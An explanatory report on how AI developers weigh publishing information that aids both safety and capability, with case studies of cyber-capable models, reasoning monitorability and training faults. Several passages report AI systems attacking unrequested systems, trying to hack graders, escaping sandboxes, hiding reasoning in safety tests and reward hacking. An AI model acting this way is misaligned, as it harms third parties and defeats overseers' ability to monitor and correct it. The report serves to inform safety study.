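# AI information that serves both safety and capability, and how developers decide what to publish

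## Why one piece of information can serve both safety and capability

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A model's capability is what it can do when someone uses it competently, whether or not anyone wants it done. These companies know a great deal about their models that outsiders can't observe, and they have to decide, document by document, how much of it to publish. Many of those decisions are difficult because facts that would help the public judge a danger would also help a competitor build a stronger model.

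### How developers make a model, and what they come to know

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next fragment from what came before. The most important method in the second stage today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the high scores. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that pretraining determines how well the basic model can compress text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and work as an agent, a system that carries out a task on its own.

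The second stage has grown in importance. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of model capability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the leading laboratories turned towards reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress, but it helps explain why a rival would want the details of that training.

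Outsiders don't know which text went into pretraining, which practice tasks and graders worked, what the training cost or which ideas failed. They also see only some of the test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies on severe risks. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Seven of the twelve commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability when testing for these dangers, so that a weak test does not hide a real danger.

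In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

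Finally, a developer knows about its own faults. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that came to light the same month. For eleven months, the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons did not run on platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models. The public learned of this because the company published it.

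Most such disclosures appear in two kinds of document. One is the system card, usually published with a new model, in which the developer reports the model's capabilities, tests, limitations and safeguards. Outsiders study these cards closely. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared several companies' cards to judge how open and checkable they were, but did not test the models themselves.

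A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer presents its argument about how much risk its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) or from automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and presents the case on misalignment in numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

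A long report can still leave information out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 edition, notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

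### Two definitions that do not exclude each other

Information is safety-relevant if it helps someone judge, reduce or prepare for harm from an AI system. It is capability-relevant if it helps someone build a more capable system, or build one sooner or more cheaply. Both definitions depend on what a reader can do with the information, not on the document's subject or its author's intentions.

Information meets either definition if even one reader can use it in the relevant way. A test result is safety-relevant if a regulator can use it to prepare for an attack, and it is also capability-relevant if a rival can use it to choose its next research project. The first use does not prevent the second. This report calls that case overlap.

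Some information is relevant almost entirely to safety or to capability. The lapse in Anthropic's filters matters to anyone who worries about biological weapons, but a rival would learn almost nothing about training from it. A cheaper way to spread a training run across many chips interests almost only builders. Much of what developers learn from studying their models, however, is relevant to both. Amodei has called current models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and into what can go wrong, and one study might yield both kinds of insight. For example, a researcher who discovers that a model learned to cheat because of a faulty grader has explained a danger and also found a way to make the next round of training more effective.

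Publication can create an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. Correction, the usual remedy for a harmful falsehood, does not work against true information such as a working recipe for a toxin.

An existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done, requires much less detail than a recipe but still shows others that trying is worthwhile. Suppose a research project would cost $30 million and earn $100 million if it succeeded. A company that puts the chance of success at one in five expects to earn $20 million, so it declines. If it then learns that a competitor has succeeded, it may raise its estimate to four in five. The expected earnings are now $80 million and the project looks attractive, although the company has learned nothing about the method. The disclosure of Model 2 gave rivals this kind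 of existence proof by showing that a model stronger than Mythos 5 could be built.

### One sentence and four readers

Developers publish statements such as "our model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software". An exploitable flaw is a programming mistake that lets an intruder make a program do what its owner forbids, such as hand over passwords. Anthropic, for example, said in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that defenders had used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software, including code that much of the internet runs on.

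A rival developer learns from the sentence that a language model can achieve the goal. It can then move staff and computing power to the problem, test whether its existing models already have the ability, and write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits flaw-finding well because a program can often check whether an attack worked. The rival still has to work out which tasks to use and how much training is needed. A rival that reached the same result months ago gains very little from the sentence.

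A would-be attacker learns from the sentence that the model is worth getting hold of. The next step is to open an account, try wordings that might slip past the safeguards, or look for a freely downloadable model with similar skill. The sentence reveals no flaws, and the attacker doesn't intend to build anything, so this use falls outside the definition of capability-relevant information. The danger comes from the use of an existing model, so a developer has to consider it separately from the effect on rivals.

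For a regulator, the sentence is a warning. Officials can respond by alerting hospitals, banks and power companies, asking software makers how quickly they can repair flaws, and demanding to know who has access to the model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) made the same argument about biology, saying that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to hear immediately.

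Officials usually want more than a one-sentence account. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about security incidents that the company had found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The office asked which models and what period the review covered, and whether the three disclosed incidents were the only ones. It also asked for the prompts the models had received and what their reasoning traces (their written-out working) showed. An overseer could reasonably want all of this, but a rival could also use it to learn how Anthropic tests its models and how the models approach a difficult task.

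A safety researcher, the fourth reader, learns which ability deserves study. They can build a test for it, find out which other models have it, and check whether a model ever uses it without being asked. But they can't verify the claim itself without knowing which software the developer tested, how often the model raised false alarms, and how much human experts helped.

Which of the four benefits most depends on which details the developer adds. A description of the training would help the rival most, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help the attacker. A success rate, with the test conditions, would mainly help the regulator and the researcher, although it would also give the rival a score to beat. A developer can therefore usually publish some details and withhold others, after asking which ones a particular reader needs and who else could use them.

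### Three reasons for withholding

Developers withhold information for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is misuse, since an attacker might use the information to hurt people. The second is that publishing it could speed up rivals, which would bring more powerful models sooner and leave less time to make them safe. The third is commercial, since a competitor that learns a valuable method for free can take customers away.

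In both of the last two cases, the developer worries about rivals reading what it publishes, but different people would be harmed. The public bears the added risk if rivals speed up, while the developer's owners lose money if rivals merely catch up. A thought experiment helps separate the two motives. If every rival had accepted a binding limit on its rate of progress, the worry about speeding them up would mostly disappear, but the commercial worry would remain.

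Companies define their reasons for withholding information loosely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, lists four grounds for redacting text before publication: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Commercial advantage falls under intellectual property, and misuse under public safety. The risk of speeding up rivals is not listed separately, although a broad reading of public safety would include it, and Anthropic states that the list is not exhaustive.

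Anthropic relied on that missing reason in November 2026, when it removed passages from METR's outside study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be "commercially sensitive" and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

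A single redaction can serve all three purposes. Suppose a passage explains how a developer trained its model to find software flaws. Removing it could keep criminals from applying the technique to a freely downloadable model, keep rivals from saving months of work, and protect the developer's lead in a profitable market. The safety reasons may be sincere, but a reader who sees only the gap cannot tell whether they would have been enough without the commercial one. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". Someone independent would have to see the removed text to assess the reasons further.

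### Why the question sharpened in 2026

Until recently, a developer could treat publication largely as a matter of good practice. In 2025, Transformer complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Decisions about publication began to matter more in September 2026, when the heads of leading companies began to call for pacing, meaning agreed or voluntary limits on how fast AI capabilities increase.

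The most prominent call came from Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage.

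His plan was for companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and for outsiders to confirm that they had done so. First, each frontier developer would give a team of independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

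Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk also backed the call. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, and described hostile first reactions from President Trump and Beijing.

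Pacing gives outsiders a much stronger claim to information, because nobody can enforce a limit on progress without measuring it. OpenAI published figures from its own pretraining that November for this reason. The relevant measurements also concern models the public has never used. Zvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relayed accounts from inside both companies that unreleased models had concealed their reasoning during safety tests.

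Yet pacing also strengthens the argument for secrecy. If AI now helps to build AI, a hint about how one company achieved this could speed up all later development at another. Anthropic's strategy depends on publishing safety methods that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that the public can examine. The strategy works best when Anthropic leads the field, but Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

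## Evidence of danger that also shows what a model can do and how it was built

When a developer warns that its model can break into well-protected computers, companies that want to test their own defences learn that the model could help them, and rivals learn that someone has managed to build one. A more convincing warning is a better advertisement to those companies and stronger evidence for rivals that such a model is possible. A vague warning reveals less, but it also gives officials less reason to act.

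### How much detail a warning can contain

The developer of a model that finds exploitable flaws in software can report only that the model has this ability. It can also publish the model's score, the design of the test, how the testers got the model to produce the result and, finally, the output itself.

A developer that says only that its model is dangerous warns the public, but rivals also learn that such a model can be built, and attackers learn that it is worth getting hold of. Readers can't tell from the statement alone how urgent the problem is.

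A score, such as success in 30 of 100 attempts, shows the size of the danger. With scores for several models, officials can see how fast the ability is growing and estimate when freely downloadable models will have it. A rival can measure how far behind it is, and a large gap shows that its own approach has room to improve. Attackers and customers can use the scores to choose a model.

The test design covers the tasks, the tools and time the model had, the number of attempts and the grading. Other researchers need these details to find mistakes in the test and to repeat it on different models. But tasks with an automatic grader are also most of what reinforcement learning requires, so a rival can use a published test to train its own model. Training on the test also makes its scores less reliable, because a model may do well on tasks it has practised and still fail at similar work elsewhere.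 Some testers therefore add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find test material and remove it from their training data. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company uses such strings to keep public alignment tests out of training.

Elicitation is the use of instructions, tools and any extra training to get a model's best performance in a test. The public needs some of these details to interpret a score, since weak elicitation can hide a danger and very elaborate elicitation can exaggerate what an ordinary user could achieve. But rivals and attackers can immediately apply the same techniques to models they already have, without paying for a new training run. Elicitation may matter less as models improve, and keeping the instructions secret protects very little if a simple request is enough.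 One user of Mythos Preview told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that the model could find more with a weak prompt than earlier models, which had needed detailed and complicated instructions.

The output is the flaw itself or a working way to exploit it. The software's maintainers need it to fix the flaw, but almost nobody else does, and an attacker could use it directly. A rival learns little from one such output about how the model was trained.

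A developer can often tell the public that a danger is possible, how the model scored and roughly how it was tested, without revealing how testers elicited the behavior or what the model produced. But outsiders then have to take more of the claim on trust.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It started a programme for selected organisations to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

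The company said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly all of them without human steering. It also published the model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger 1,507 past flaws from a description of each, alongside that of its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave technical details only of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, and only of some of those. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

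For many of the flaws that still needed repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same string, but nobody can in practice recover the file from the string or create a different file that matches it. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the description it wrote in April, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had that description when it published the hash. Until then, outsiders know only that a description exists and can't judge whether the flaw is serious.

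Anthropic also said briefly that the skill came from the model's strong coding and reasoning. This is useful to the public because it means the danger can appear in a model that nobody trained for hacking, so every developer of a good coding model should test for it. It also helps rivals that want the skill, because they learn that they can get much of the way there by making their models better at programming.

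The decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview rested mainly on its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could also find complex flaws, but that Anthropic's testers worried most about its ability to exploit them. A flaw that nobody can exploit does no harm, so the difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters when judging how dangerous the model was.

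Defenders used the warning. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risks. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that he thought the restriction was justified.

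It is harder to tell what rivals gained. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI almost certainly could not have developed a frontier model from scratch in five weeks, so it must have already done most of the work in April. A company further behind might have learned more. How much any rival gained depends on what it would have known anyway, which is the main question in estimating a publication's net effect.

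### What outsiders could check

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with all the public evidence the group could find. It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reached a much firmer conclusion about exploiting them.

To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models because, Epoch AI found, they had sometimes tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received in April. Several of their tests were also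 so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

The review also shows how missing detail limits the use of published test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no other model had completed it. But the institute did not give the model's average progress on the task, so Epoch AI couldn't include the result in its index. Epoch AI did include scores from a private test by the security company XBOW, though it couldn't confirm further details of that test. It left out Anthropic's own new measurements of exploit writing, partly because the highest achievable score was unclear.

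The ability to find flaws was harder to assess because no public test was difficult enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use. People who search far more code will find more flaws even with an older model.

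Some evidence suggested that older models were nearly as good. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE could make this comparison because Anthropic had published the details of repaired flaws, so the disclosure also helped sceptics. But recognising a known flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large body of code. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

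Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were severe. Anthony Grieco, chief security officer of Cisco, a launch partner, described a similar benefit to Insurance Journal. Checking false alarms takes experts' time, so having fewer of them could matter a good deal even if older models could have found the same flaws.

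Testers with access to the model could answer some further questions. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier ones and showed a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that, even with direct access, the testers could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, which is the most important question for a bank or a power company.

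### Whether the warning was marketing

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to sell its models. The essay *Against credulous AI hype*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and accompanying documents as advertising, aimed mainly at customers and investors. It recommends significant scepticism, using Mythos as an example, but does not claim that everything in this material is false.

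The suspicion has some basis. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's "most capable frontier model to date" and reports a striking leap in its scores, as marketing material would. Axios reported that major companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to such models. Anthropic also planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free use ran out. A warning that the model was too dangerous for most people probably made it more attractive to those who could get it.

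Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer on Mythos the essay had criticised, replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He put the chance that people had overstated these capabilities at 50/50, but disputed that the less impressive test results settled the question.

A company can profit from true warnings as well as false ones, so its motives don't show whether a warning is accurate. Outside checks are a better test. They provide good support for Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws, but its claim of a leap in finding them remains doubtful. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that general access would probably have forced defenders to repair flaws much faster.

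The suspicion also pushes developers to publish details that can help rivals and attackers, because readers who regard every warning as a possible advertisement will want scores, test designs and examples before they believe it. A developer can reduce this risk by letting independent testers examine the model, since readers are more likely to believe the testers than the developer.

### Results before and after safeguards

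A score also depends on whether the testers left the model's safeguards on. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should report results from before and after they add safeguards.

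Results from before the safeguards are added show what the model can do. Regulators need them to plan for the worst case, in which someone tricks the model into ignoring its training or steals its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Results from after the safeguards are added show whether they work. A model with poor safeguards might still look safe because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous, in which case the next, more knowledgeable version would be unexpectedly dangerous. A model might also look safe because its safeguards are excellent, even though it could do great harm if they failed.

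To show the difference, FAR.AI tested four models current at the time. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
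|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often, which the first column alone doesn't show. In the second column alone, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look alike, although o1 would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues stressed that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

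Results from before safeguards are also more useful to a rival, because they show more clearly what the developer has achieved. A low score after safeguards could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to share it, and a rival can't tell which. An attacker benefits more from the results after safeguards, because they show which company's protections fail most often.

FAR.AI's recommendations partly account for this problem. At a minimum, a company would say whether its model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, which reveals little more than that the capability exists. The researchers also asked companies to consider publishing raw scores, and wanted government institutes to test the unprotected model. Reporting tiers for biological tests are also meant to give officials more information than the public.

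Developers now do much of their testing with some safeguards off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives results for attempts to get harmful answers from the model without the released product's filters. But the model tested had still been trained to refuse such requests. These results therefore fall between FAR.AI's two categories and understate what someone could do with a version that also had that training removed.

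Testing models without safeguards has its own dangers. In the incidents that prompted Rep. Casar's questions, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems while taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic later explained that the models ran without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and that a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the internet. After the incidents, Anthropic checked the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents.

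The company had in effect published a before-and-after comparison, which reassures people who use the released model and also shows everyone what the unprotected one might do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with new rules for testers, including requirements for an isolated environment and continuous monitoring.

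### Why OpenAI hid its first model's reasoning

Test results show what a model did but not always why. To find out why, researchers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. About forty researchers from competing companies and other institutions argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this text gives developers a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour.

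When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the model's developers, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company did this to protect the chain of thought from "supervision pressure".

According to this argument, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if reinforcement learning grades only the results, not the reasoning. But once users can read the reasoning, they will complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and the company will want to train those passages away. The model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good while still behaving badly. OpenAI could hide the reasoning from users so that it can be left ungraded and therefore more honest.

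Pachocki gave a second reason in a footnote: preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another, usually larger, model and trains its own model to produce similar text. If that text includes the reasoning as well as the answers, the weaker model also learns how to reach the answers, which is a large part of what makes a reasoning model valuable. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling frontier models, including by copying their reasoning steps.

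Pachocki wrote that monitoring had always been the bigger priority. People outside OpenAI can't easily verify his claim because, unusually, safety and commercial motives both favored secrecy. That secrecy deprived independent researchers of the best evidence about how the model behaves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the chains of thought were one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together how the company's models had attacked Hugging Face.

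A developer can reduce that drawback by publishing a few examples, because a researcher can learn a lot from a single case, while distillation requires a large amount of reasoning. Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Other researchers can now examine that reasoning and dispute Anthropic's interpretation, but the transcript contains far too little text for a rival to train a model.

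### Astra and the cost of explaining a weaker safeguard

OpenAI faced a different decision in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The company stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people and programs reading the model's reasoning were less able to tell what it was doing.

OpenAI measured this by having a second model act as a monitor. Astra carried out a task, and the monitor then answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI gave the monitor Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. According to the OpenAI system card, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length. A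 monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

The public can learn from these results that a safeguard has weakened and by roughly how much, but not why Astra writes less. The card's short account of training doesn't cover the model's architecture, which is how the calculations inside it are arranged.

The publication The Information had reported a possible cause days earlier. Part of Astra's architecture apparently used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once and then writes the next piece of text. To reason further, it has to write down an intermediate step and read it back. A looped model can send its intermediate results through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass can do some of the reasoning, but it leaves only numbers, which people can't read.

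Kahn reported that in some studies, looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A rival would like to know whether that saving also holds in a frontier model. If OpenAI had named loops as the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability, it would have explained a danger but also shown rivals a possible way to save money.

OpenAI's researchers denied that loops were the cause. Pachocki said that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. He listed three in his essay: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, which training has to supervise; they have become better at controlling their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need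 to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that his colleague Tomek Korbak likewise attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence.

A model might write less because it is more intelligent, or because it does some of the work in its loops instead of writing it out, and the published measurements fit either explanation. OpenAI could separate the two by comparing otherwise similar models with and without loops. The results would answer the safety question, but they would also show rivals how much the loops improve performance.

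Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies imitating it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Pachocki shared the concern but blamed the press, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). By this argument, the news did harm because rivals learned from it that a leading laboratory had found the method worth using.

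But the news did not reveal the method. A Bloomberg column in Mint pointed out that academics had studied silent reasoning for years. Soon after the release, the AI researcher Raschka published a detailed explanation of looped transformers that drew on recent papers. Rivals mainly learned that OpenAI had apparently made the method work in a large commercial model, while the public learned that the company might be giving up some of its ability to supervise its models. Without the leak, safety researchers would have had the measurements but no reason to ask about the architecture.

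Developers may be able to limit what they disclose to a single number. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, supports a proposal that companies should say how far their architectures allow reasoning that nobody can read. The paper describes a number that approximates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing anything down. An overseer could compare this number between models and object if it rose. A rival would not learn the design from it, although a sudden jump would strongly suggest that the developer had changed something important.

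### Faults in training environments

Anthropic has gone further in explaining what went wrong during training. Its explanations concern training environments, the practice tasks and graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. A model can learn to exploit a weakness in a grader and collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic wrote in its August account of its security and alignment work that faulty environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

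In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier saved version and changed the training environments.

The Anthropic risk report describes a second fault, a technical error that let the grading programs see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its practice attempts. Pachocki had wanted to prevent this kind of supervision at OpenAI. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way the model reasons, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

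By April, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including weak graders and broken tasks. It then trained a separate model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the claim that faulty environments can cause serious misalignment, but does not show that they caused any particular incident.

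These disclosures help other developers avoid the same mistakes. A company that learns to look for notes to an imaginary reviewer may avoid wasting days of computing. The details also reveal part of what Anthropic trains its models to do. To show how much of the model's reasoning the grading error had compromised, the company named the affected areas, which were the use of graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

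In a footnote to its paragraph on the error, Anthropic said it had removed some content to protect intellectual property. Readers can't tell whether the missing text describes the error in more detail or covers an ordinary part of the training. The company said some outside reviewers would see the removed passages and comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

Disclosure also exposed Anthropic to criticism. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the nonprofit Redwood Research argued that the errors Anthropic had admitted showed the company's internal controls were not good enough. The criticism may be fair, but a company that made the same errors and said nothing would have escaped it.

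Outsiders can combine a published percentage with other public data to estimate what happened during a model's training. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training, and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut, in about 0.01% of attempts. The LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* uses public data to estimate that the model made on the order of 100 million practice attempts. At the reported rate, it would have escaped roughly 10,000 times. The post's writer was about 70% confident that this practice had made the model better at hacking. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that the escapes might have been no harder than the intended tasks and that hacking requires much the same skills as programming.

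The writer argued that Anthropic should have reported how many times the model escaped, since the number would have alarmed people much sooner. But dividing that number by the escape rate gives the number of attempts in the training run. If Anthropic had reported 10,000 escapes as well as a rate of 0.01%, rivals could have worked out that the run contained about 100 million attempts. Another commenter asked for the rate in each phase of training, which would show whether the model was learning to escape more often or whether Anthropic's repairs were working. Those rates could also give rivals some idea of how the model's behaviour developed over the run.

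## Safety methods that also make AI systems more capable

Safety research can be harder to handle than a warning. A warning helps rivals through the details it contains, but a method that reduces a danger may itself improve the model. It may make the model more useful, help developers understand how models work and so build better ones, or fix a fault that had kept the developer from releasing the model or training it further.

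### Training models on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed example. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers wanted models to do what people asked, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so they trained models on people's judgements.

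*InstructionCP* (2024) lists the three steps of OpenAI's version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, the model writes several answers to each request, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the main model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the main model in small steps towards higher scores. Because the reward model scores these answers in place of people, a limited number of rankings can guide a great deal of training.

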